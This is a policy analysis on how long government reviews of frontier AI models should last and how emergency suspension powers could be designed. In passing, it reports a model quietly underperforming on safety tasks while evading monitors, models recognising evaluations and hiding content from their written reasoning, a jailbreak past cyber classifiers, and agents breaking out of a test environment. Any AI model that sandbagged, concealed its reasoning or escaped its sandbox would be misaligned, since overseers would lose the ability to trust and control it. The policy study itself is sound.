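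Suppose a model finds 200 equally serious flaws in programs with equally many users. The programs' makers have fixed 180 of them, and 70% of users have installed those fixes. Although 90% of the flaws have fixes, defenders have closed only 63% of the openings, because a fix protects only the users who install it. An early release may be most dangerous during the patch gap, just after the fixes come out.

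Reviewers would have reason to delay a release if many flaws remained unfixed at hospitals, power companies and other organizations whose systems are hard to update. But they can count only the flaws that somebody has found, and attackers may use the model differently and find others. Some old devices will never receive a fix, so a rule that required every flaw to be repaired would keep the model off the market indefinitely. Counting unfixed flaws is more useful for deciding who should get the model early, as Project Glasswing's members did.

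### What testing can miss

A capability test shows what testers could get a model to do, and an attacker may be able to get it to do more. UK AISI and CAISI let Kimi K3 use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on the simulated company network. An attacker can pay for more tokens or build better tools around the model. Testers can therefore reasonably conclude that a model is dangerous if it succeeds at the test, but they should be more cautious about concluding that it is safe if it fails.

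A model may hold back during testing. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A low score could therefore reflect unwillingness as well as inability, though this finding does not prove that Astra did worse on purpose in government tests. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are also learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Testers then have to guess how a model that behaved well under observation would act elsewhere.

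Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to tell these cases apart. If the model writes that it is in a test and should appear harmless, they know not to trust the result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned on December 2 that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Written reasoning reveals less as models become able to work out more without it. In one experiment, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their work. According to Ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model solved problems that would take about six.

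UK AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would hide something without being told to. The institute still considers monitoring models' reasoning useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. A review that depends on reading this reasoning is therefore likely to become less reliable.

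Changes to the product can also make a result out of date. Within weeks of launch, Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's cyber classifiers with one that blocked more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests. That may well have been an improvement, but testers who had examined the original could not know how well the new version stopped dangerous requests. A developer could rerun the relevant attacks after each important change and send the results to the reviewers, without repeating the whole review.

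Finally, a developer's own staff and automated agents may use a model for months before its release. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during that period, so a check just before the public launch would have come too late. Some evaluators told Axios that outsiders should test models during training. For the most capable models, outsiders would check the security of the weights and the test environment before the developer lets agents run with few restrictions. They would check the safeguards later, once there is a finished product to attack.

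## How long a review before release should last

The White House chose the length of its review before agencies had built the tests. On May 21, 2026, President Trump was set to sign a draft of Executive Order 14409 that would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model. IT Pro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* and The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* relay reports by CNN and The Information that some AI companies wanted 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, and the order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

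The reported arguments were mostly about business and China, and none concerned how many days a test takes. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, David Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives said the longer period would slow product releases. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign the draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with securing the 30 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order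 had barely changed.

All three numbers are also ceilings. A developer that gives the government a model for three days has stayed within "up to 30 days".

### How long testers have had

Developers and testers have published how long some reviews before release took. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect these times and spot-checked the results. The table gives a selection. METR tests what models can do on their own, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

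| Model and launch | Outside testers | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months, with several unfinished versions |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with access 4 weeks before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
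| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had longer with GPT-5 than with either earlier model in the table, so these figures don't show a steady decline. They also leave out every model whose developer published no testing time. But most of the periods are far shorter than 30 days, which fits what some testers told Axios in July 2026, that they were getting days instead of weeks.

Testers used to have much more time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that testers had six months with the model. According to a count cited by R&D World (2026), a leading developer released a frontier model about every 170 days in 2023 and every 49 days in early 2026. Six months of testing therefore took roughly one release cycle in 2023 but would now take almost four.

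Two published standards recommend an intermediate length. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially new systems. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the 30-day American maximum is roughly as long as the minimum in the EU code.

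Testers sometimes get no time to review a model before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), summarising a Telegraph report, said the Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, but had reversed that request by October 11.

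Outsiders cannot tell how long the American government's reviews last. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued the administration for documents about its AI testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The White House still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

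### What testers can do with more weeks

With one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and try basic ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that this mostly reveals obvious weaknesses. Testers usually have no time to design a new test, build tools that help the model perform at its best, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Apollo Research, for example, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26, before the launch on February 5. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

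Some abilities also take a long time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. This is a single recollection about an old model, but a 30-day review would have ended before then.

A review has to leave time for the developer to fix any problem testers find and for testers to check the fix. METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI launched the model six days later, on August 7. Six days would be enough to change a setting, but Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. If a fix takes 15 days and retesting takes three, testers in a 30-day review have to find the flaw by day 12.

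Deeper access to the model can save testers some time because they need fewer repetitions to get a reliable result. But they also need time to learn to use this access, and a developer can't fully make up for a rushed review by sharing more data.

Defenders can use the time before a public launch to repair software, but only if they have the model. In the first month of Project Glasswing, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to R&D World. The order's 30 days come before the trusted partners get access. Extending those 30 days would delay such repairs, but giving the partners more time with the model before launch would allow more of them.

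A longer review helps businesses mainly if they know when it will end, and the executive order sets no end date. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn companies that the review could delay their access to new AI capabilities.

### The chance of finding a flaw in time

A simple calculation shows how much a longer review might help. Suppose a new AI model has one serious flaw, and testers would take 60 days on average to find it. If they have the same chance of finding it each day until they do, the chance that they have found it by day *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/60).

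Suppose also that release multiplies the number of people probing the model by 20, which cuts the average time to discovery from 60 days to three. The right-hand column shows the chance that testers miss the flaw and somebody finds it within three days of launch.

| Length of review | Found before launch | Missed, then found within 3 days of launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% |
| 14 days | 21% | 50% |
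| 30 days | 39% | 38% |
| 90 days | 78% | 14% |

A 90-day review is twice as likely to find the flaw as a 30-day one, but each extra month adds less than the one before. The first 30 days add 39 percentage points to the chance of finding it, the next 30 add 24, and the 30 after that add 14. Testers would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance, roughly what they had with GPT-4.

Adding testers has the same effect as adding days. Twice as many testers would find the flaw in 30 days on average. A 30-day review would then catch it 63% of the time, as often as a 60-day review with the original team.

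If the model has ten such flaws, even a 90-day review has only an 8% chance of finding all of them. Real flaws also vary in how hard they are to find. Testers find the easy ones early, and no length of review will reveal a flaw that nobody thinks to look for. The table is therefore more useful for comparing review lengths than for judging how safe a model is after a review.

### Would more time have prevented the June order?

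Fable 5 had a fairly thorough review by the standards of 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of testing. In the month before launch, the company doubled the staff working on the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model on June 9, concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but Amazon's chief executive reported a way around them two days later.

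This is less surprising under the simple model than it sounds. If the testing lasted four weeks and the same assumptions hold, there is about a 31% chance that testers would miss a flaw and somebody would find it within two days of launch. With 90 days of testing, the chance would be 11%.

But the dispute in June was mostly about how serious the bypass was. If Anthropic's own testers had found the same technique in May, the company might well have considered it minor and launched on schedule.

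A longer review alone would probably not have changed the outcome. It would have helped if government testers had found the technique and told Anthropic that they considered it unacceptable. The two sides could then have argued about it, and Anthropic could have built the new classifier, before Fable 5 launched. But for that they needed an agreed way to rate a jailbreak, which they did not have. And if officials were mainly worried about which foreign organisations had Mythos, as some of the reporting suggests, no amount of testing would have prevented the order.

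### How many models would be under review at once

The average number of models under review at any time equals the number submitted per day multiplied by the number of days each review takes. The United States has roughly five frontier developers, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. If each developer releases a model every 49 days, reviewers would receive one about every ten days. They would then have about three models under review at a time if each review took 30 days, and about nine if it took 90.

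R&D World attributes the 49-day figure only to "one tracker", but Anthropic's launch dates allow a rough check. Between February 5 and June 9, 2026, the company released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, with an average gap of 31 days. The gaps between the larger steps, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and then Fable 5.1, were 61, 63 and 84 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6. So 49 days is plausible, but the figure depends heavily on which releases are counted.

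| Days between one developer's releases | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (every notable model) | 2.3 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| 49 (the tracker's median) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| 63 (larger steps only) | 1.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

The table shows the average number of models under review at once. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects that 90 days is "more than an entire product cycle", which is correct on any of these counts. A developer would often finish its next model while the government was still testing the last one.

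A longer review gives each model more attention only if the agency also hires more people. CAISI had roughly 30 staff by Rasser's count. If all of them did nothing but reviews, and five developers each released a model every 49 days, each model would get about 290 days of staff time. The agency could use that time by assigning ten people for 30 days or about three people for 90 days. With a fixed staff and a steady flow of models, a longer review therefore means fewer testers per model, whereas Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays constant and the hours of work increase. Three testers would find the flaw in the earlier example only about a third as quickly as ten, so the gain from 39% to 78% would disappear.

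Some of the work, such as waiting for the developer's fix, takes time however many people are testing. But a government would find more flaws by doubling the testing staff than by doubling the number of days. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects a shortage of experts, whom the industry pays far more than the agency does, to limit CAISI more than computing power will.

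### What delay costs

Everyone who would have used the new model has to wait, including defenders who are not among the trusted partners. A small hospital may lose more from a three-month delay than a large bank that got the model early. These losses are hard to measure because nobody knows which bugs the new model would have found.

Foreign competitors keep developing their models while an American model is under review. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell their own models.

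In Raschka's December comparison, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed one. If every closed model had come out 90 days later and nothing else had changed, the lead would have shrunk to three days. But Chinese developers would probably have slowed down too, because some of them learn from the answers of public American models. Epoch AI estimated the lead in cyber skills at six to seven months, so a 90-day delay would have left about half of it.

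A fixed delay does not have to slow progress permanently. If models that would have come out every 49 days are each delayed by 90 days, customers still get a new one every 49 days after the initial wait. Developers can also keep working on the next model during the review. Sacks's worry about innovation applies more to reviews of uncertain length, which make it hard to schedule staff and computing power. It also applies more to small developers that cannot pay their bills for three months without revenue from the new product.

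Developers would also have a reason to describe releases as minor. Suppose a rule requires a review whenever a model scores at least ten points higher on a cyber test than the previous release. A developer could release a model every month, each scoring four points higher than the last, and never need a review. If the rule instead compared each model with the last one that officials reviewed, the third release would be 12 points higher and would need a review. The American threshold depends on a model's measured abilities, so developers cannot avoid it by choosing a modest version number, but the order does not settle when a covered model needs a second review after an update.

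A long review can also hold a powerful model inside the company for longer. Staff may keep using it to write code or do research while outsiders know little about it, and agents may have the same opportunities to cause damage as those that broke into Hugging Face. The framework may limit such use during the 30 days. In November, Dario Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but that was for using a model to build its successor, not for selling it.

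### Testing earlier, releasing in steps and varying the length

Testers can start before the model is finished. For GPT-4o, outside experts received versions from different stages of training beginning in early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch. Testers with this kind of access could build and debug their tests on an early version, then repeat the important ones on the final model. The final review could then be short without rushing the testers.

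A model may change a lot between an early test and its release. Charnock and colleagues raise this as a problem even within 20 business days, so a good result from March may not apply in May. Testers have to know what changed, and the final version's safeguards need their own check. The White House reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to prepare. Officials could ask for both an early version and a near-final one.

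A staged release can reveal flaws while most attackers still have no access, because more users find more flaws. Suppose a limited release increases the number of people probing the model fivefold. A flaw that would have taken an average of 60 days to find would then take 12, and the chance of finding it within 30 days would rise from 39% to 92%. The benefit depends on whether the early users look for flaws. About 20 approved companies got GPT-5.6 first, but companies that use a model for ordinary work are unlikely to attack its safeguards, so a developer would need to pay some of them to try.

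The length of a review can also depend on how much the model has improved. Five developers that each release a model every 49 days produce about 37 models a year. Suppose 25 of these are small updates that need seven days of review, ten are substantially new and need 30, and two are jumps like Mythos Preview that need 90. On average, fewer than two models would be under review at once, compared with three if every review took 30 days. This would leave the agency more staff for the two models that worry it most.

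Basing the review's length on the size of the improvement seems better than using any single number, but somebody has to measure the improvement first. A developer that wants a short review has a reason to underestimate it, so officials could run the same quick tests on every model in the first few days. If they also published the possible lengths in advance, customers would know the longest delay to plan for, even before they knew which length applied. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's review might be too short to identify some risks. A longer review for large improvements would address that concern without delaying every update.

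### When the clock runs out

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if officials miss it. OpenAI proposed one in June 2026, in a plan for a federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by statute, but could only recommend changes. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff, computing power or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

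This rule protects developers from an agency that delays a model by doing nothing, and it tells customers the latest date a review could hold up a release. But Khan points out that the review would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest. An overloaded agency would have to let even the most dangerous model through. The developer would remain liable for severe harm, but liability cannot undo a catastrophe. She suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or giving it a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the model's release.

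The agency would often be overloaded. If it can handle three reviews at once, three are under way on average, and launches come at random, it will have more than three reviews under way about 35% of the time. Real launches also cluster. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. A developer with a worrying model could choose a busy month to submit it.

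In American drug regulation, what happens when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't respond in time depends on the stage. A company may begin testing a new drug on people, in a small and closely watched trial, 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA orders it to wait. Before the company can sell the drug to the public, it needs the FDA's approval. The FDA aims to finish most standard reviews within ten months and priority reviews within six, and if it misses the date, the drug stays off the market.

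A deadline can affect the quality of a review even if missing it does not automatically release the product. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The effect is plausible because officials close to a deadline have a reason to stop looking for problems, but its size is uncertain, and reviews of AI models might not show a similar effect.

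A law on frontier models could borrow the two defaults. If officials had not finished by day 30, the developer could give the model to a limited group of users. Before general release, the agency could extend the review once, by 14 days, if it explained in writing what it still had to test. After day 44, the developer could launch unless officials had found a specific danger. The clock would stop if the developer gave testers access late or changed the model substantially, much as the FDA can extend a review when a company submits major new data.

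Under such a rule, an understaffed agency could still miss a danger, and 14 days may be too short to build and retest a fix. But defenders could start work on day 30, and customers would know that the agency's delays could not push the launch past day 44. Congress could also see from the extensions how often the agency ran out of time, which would be better evidence for setting the review's length than the bargaining of May 2026.

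## Rules that allow emergency action and remain predictable

Somebody may find a way around a model's safeguards the week after launch, however long the review lasted. Legislators can't predict when this will happen, but they can set the conditions, procedure and limits of the response in advance. Doing so barely slows officials in an emergency and may even save time, because they don't have to search for a law they can use.

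### Grounded aircraft and restraining orders

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft through an emergency airworthiness directive. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period, as American law permits when an agency has good cause. Airlines still knew in advance who could issue such a directive and on what grounds, because FAA rules provide for one when an aircraft has an unsafe condition that others of the same design probably share. The directive covered only aircraft with that kind of panel, and each could fly again after its owner inspected it using an FAA-approved method.

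The airlines did not know how long this would take, but they knew what still had to happen, and their other aircraft kept flying. The FAA approved the inspection method on January 24, 18 days after the directive. The June controls on Fable 5 also lasted 18 days.

Officials who have the power to act quickly do not always do so. When a second 737 MAX 8 crashed on March 10, 2019, China grounded the type the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA waited until March 13, then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

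Courts have a similar tool, the temporary restraining order. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before that side could be heard. The order must state the hour it was issued, describe the injury and explain why the judge did not wait. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. The person it restrains can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice to the party who obtained it. The order is brief and open to early challenge because the judge has heard only one side.

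Neither approach carries over completely to AI. The FAA can publish a description of a loose panel without making the defect worse, but attackers can copy a jailbreak that officials describe in detail, so officials may have to keep some of their reasons confidential. Airlines can inspect aircraft one at a time and return each to service, but a hosted AI model is a single product shared by all its customers, and there is no agreed test for whether its safeguards have been repaired. The FAA also has thousands of safety staff, far more than CAISI.

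A judge has no stake in a request for an emergency order, but in June the officials who wanted Fable 5 offline wrote the order themselves. Rule 65 normally requires the applicant to put up money to compensate the other side if the order was wrong, but it exempts the federal government. An AI law that copied the rule unchanged would leave the developer, and every business that depends on it, to bear the losses from a mistaken suspension.

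### The Atlantic Council's proposal

The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, based its proposal on the June shutdown. It wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model already on sale, and Congress to write them into law. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as a national emergency rather than an ordinary bug, how much notice must be given before an order takes effect, and how to appeal or narrow the order. CAISI would make the technical finding, and CISA would provide threat information. BIS, the export-control bureau, could enforce a restriction only on the basis of CAISI's finding.

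For emergencies the proposal adds three limits, which it borrows from sanctions and foreign-investment law:

1. Before suspending public access to a model, the executive branch has to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm".
2. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers receive the finding within 48 hours.
3. The order expires after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence.

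The second and third limits barely slow emergency action, because they apply after the model is offline. The first is a problem because, read literally, it requires harm that has already begun and spread. Officials could suspend a model during a wave of attacks but not the day before, even though some of the worst harms are permanent. Amazon's researchers had hurt nobody when they got past Fable 5's safeguards. A better test would be whether severe harm is likely before the ordinary process could finish. The rest of the proposal works just as well with that wording.

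### What should trigger an order

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would base the decision to suspend a model on its risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors proposed it on July 23. The July text would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must be likely to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escape human control.

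A customer can tell from this definition that many cases are excluded, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. However, the test is less exact than it looks, because its numbers cover only the size of the harm. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and officials could reasonably disagree about whether that means a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand.

The bill's definition of the risk excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". In June, Anthropic's main defence was that other AI models could produce the same results as Fable 5. This exclusion would not have covered that defence, because those models are also foundation models. Anthropic would have had to rely on another phrase in the bill, which requires that the model's help with a weapon be "not publicly available". Congress should decide before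 an emergency whether help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available, because the answer determines whether a model's capability gain is measured against older software or against every model on the market.

The American review uses a classified threshold instead. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may need to stay secret but objects that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". Publishing the kinds of harm tested for, but not the test questions, would meet both concerns. When officials make a finding, they could likewise publish the model's name, the type of danger and its severity, and keep the prompts confidential.

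### Who makes the finding and who enforces it

Rasser separates the problem of creating an evaluator from that of giving somebody the authority to act on its findings, which the June order treated as one. Officials resort to export law if nobody has that authority, and they issue orders based on one company's unchecked report if there is no evaluator.

Requiring two agencies to agree prevents many mistaken orders, but it also means missing more real dangers. If ten of 100 warnings are real, an agency that confirms 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones would order 27 suspensions, 18 of them mistaken. If a second agency with the same accuracy has to agree, and its errors are independent, the total falls to about 12, with fewer than four mistaken. The government would then miss about two real dangers instead of one. In practice, the reduction in mistaken orders would be smaller, because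 both agencies would probably be reading the same report.

Because missing a real threat could do serious harm, one compromise would let a single agency order a narrow block for three days but require both agencies to agree to a full suspension, which does more damage. Officials could then respond on the same evening as a warning.

The FRONTIER Act has a weaker separation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a new under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license independent evaluators. The commerce secretary, who appoints the under secretary, would have to consult this official before issuing an emergency order but could issue one over the official's objection. This consultation would restrain the secretary very little in a dispute like June's, where politics and technical evidence were hard to separate.

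### Measures short of a shutdown

Rasser proposes remedies that become stricter as the risk grows. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people who misuse it, officials could require narrower access and better logs. They would impose temporary restrictions only if someone could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, and issue an emergency order only if the threat were acute. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help match a jailbreak to a remedy, if a public body scored the jailbreak.

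Under the FRONTIER Act, an order may cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or channels of access, and it may apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. The secretary could therefore block a model narrowly, but the bill does not require the secretary to choose the narrowest measure that would work. A narrow order is also useless if the developer has no way to carry it out.

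The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill, deals with the second problem. Large developers would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, end access to it, or suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. This last step would help downstream businesses most. If a hospital's software switched automatically to last year's model, it would lose some quality, but the staff might not notice right away.

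The two bills complement each other. If developers had to build the narrow tools in advance and officials had to use the mildest one that would contain the danger, officials who ordered a full suspension would have to explain why nothing milder was enough. That explanation would also be the most useful part of the record for a court.

### Reasons, expiry and appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a finished technical assessment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. In the order, the secretary has to describe the danger, set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the order. It lapses after 45 days at most.

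A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing inside the department, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. If the developer applies on the day it receives the order and the secretary uses all 30 days, the provisional order ends by day 37 unless the secretary replaces it with a final order. Final orders last 90 days. The secretary can renew them any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The secretary also cannot reissue a lapsed provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Otherwise, officials could get around the expiry date by reissuing the same order every month.

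Judicial review is the weakest part of the bill. Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without any judge looking at the evidence. The public might not have seen the order either, because the secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, but not provisional orders.

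The Center for American Progress goes further, calling for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the restriction, whatever legal authority the president used. Covering every authority is important because June's order relied on an export statute. If Congress attached safeguards only to a new emergency power, officials could avoid them by using an existing one.

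Judicial review helps a suspended developer only if the court rules before the order expires. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a court ruled the designation unlawful in August. A ruling that took five months would come too late to lift a 30-day suspension, though the next company could learn something from it. A law could let the developer ask a judge within days for a limited decision on whether officials made the required finding and whether any evidence supports it. Federal judges already read classified material in private when a case requires it, and they can see whether a finding contains any evidence without deciding how dangerous the model is.

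The proposals differ on how long a first order should last. Rule 65 allows 14 days, the Atlantic Council 30 and the FRONTIER Act up to 45, while the AI Kill Switch Act sets no limit. The only test was in June, when Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build and check its classifier. A 14-day order would probably have required one extension and a 30-day order none. Thirty days seems a reasonable maximum for a full suspension, with a duty to end it sooner if the danger has passed. One case is weak evidence for any limit, which is a reason to let Congress review the limit after the first few orders.

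### Customers and competitors

Only the AI Kill Switch Act requires anyone to tell customers about an order. A developer under an order must notify each operator and user, as far as practicable, that the order exists and how it may affect them. The law could make this notice more useful by requiring it to include the order's expiry date, because a firm that builds on Claude through Amazon's cloud needs that date more than the government's reasons.

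Customers also have less access to the procedure than the developer does. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department's hearing is open only to the developer. In June, Anthropic negotiated while its customer Legion went to court. Anthropic could accept a private settlement, but Legion wanted to know whether the order was legal. If only the developer can start an appeal, every case may be settled before anyone answers that question. Letting customers submit evidence of their losses would be a modest improvement and need not delay an order.

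Equal treatment is hard to write into an emergency rule because the warning usually concerns one model. Officials should not have to test the whole market before they act, but the rule could require them to try the same technique on comparable models within a set period, perhaps ten days, and publish whether any met the same threshold. If a rival's model fails in the same way, either it gets an order too or the first order loses its justification. None of the July bills imposes this duty. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would stop a developer from evading the order under a new name.

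The FRONTIER Act also makes its procedure the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an attempt to do so by other means. This is the strongest protection for predictability in any of the proposals, but it applies only when the government acts on that ground, and Lutnick's letter of June 12 gave no ground at all. A future secretary could send the same letter, describe the problem as the diversion of technology to China, and argue that the restriction had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

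### The proposals in December 2026

None of these ideas is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills in Congress: Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares these bills with the Kill Switch bill and the Atlantic Council's plan.

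| Proposal | What officials could stop | How fast | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Public access to a model already on sale | After a written finding | Notice to Congress in 48 hours, expiry after 30 days, an appeal |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part | At once, on a preliminary judgement | Expiry after 45 days at most, a hearing in the department, courts only after a final order |
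| AI Kill Switch Act | A large developer's model, after an incident | At once, when officials determine that an incident has occurred | A decision within five days of a petition, then an appeals court; no expiry |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | Before release | Evaluation by independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency halts almost as soon as the law passes, most other measures after 18 months | Safety standards set by the government, with its own evaluators inside companies |

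The AI Kill Switch Act is the narrowest. Its sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have already happened. The listed incidents are a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A jailbreak by a human attacker is not on the list, so the bill would not have supported the June order. It might not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face either, because the definition excludes events during "structured testing" and OpenAI's models were taking a test when they broke out. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models reached someone else's servers.

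The MONITOR Act would instead require approval before an advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. For a developer, a written approval would still be better than the conversations that preceded GPT-5.6. Prior approval would not replace an emergency power, because an approved model can turn out to be dangerous after release.

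*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. They think its biggest problem is that most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The secretary would have an emergency power for at least several months before the standards that could make its use predictable were in place. Congress could reduce the risk of unpredictable use by having the expiry date and the right of appeal take effect on the same day as the power.

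The politics have changed since the summer. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also have overridden state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, but Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the first FRONTIER Act, has not formally signed on to the revision. All bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

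In May, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed a cybersecurity bill amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly.

### What the heads of the companies want

Dario Amodei called for a power of this kind before he was subject to one. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment shows that it poses unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he went further and accepted government power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside evaluators inside the companies, though he opposes a general pause.

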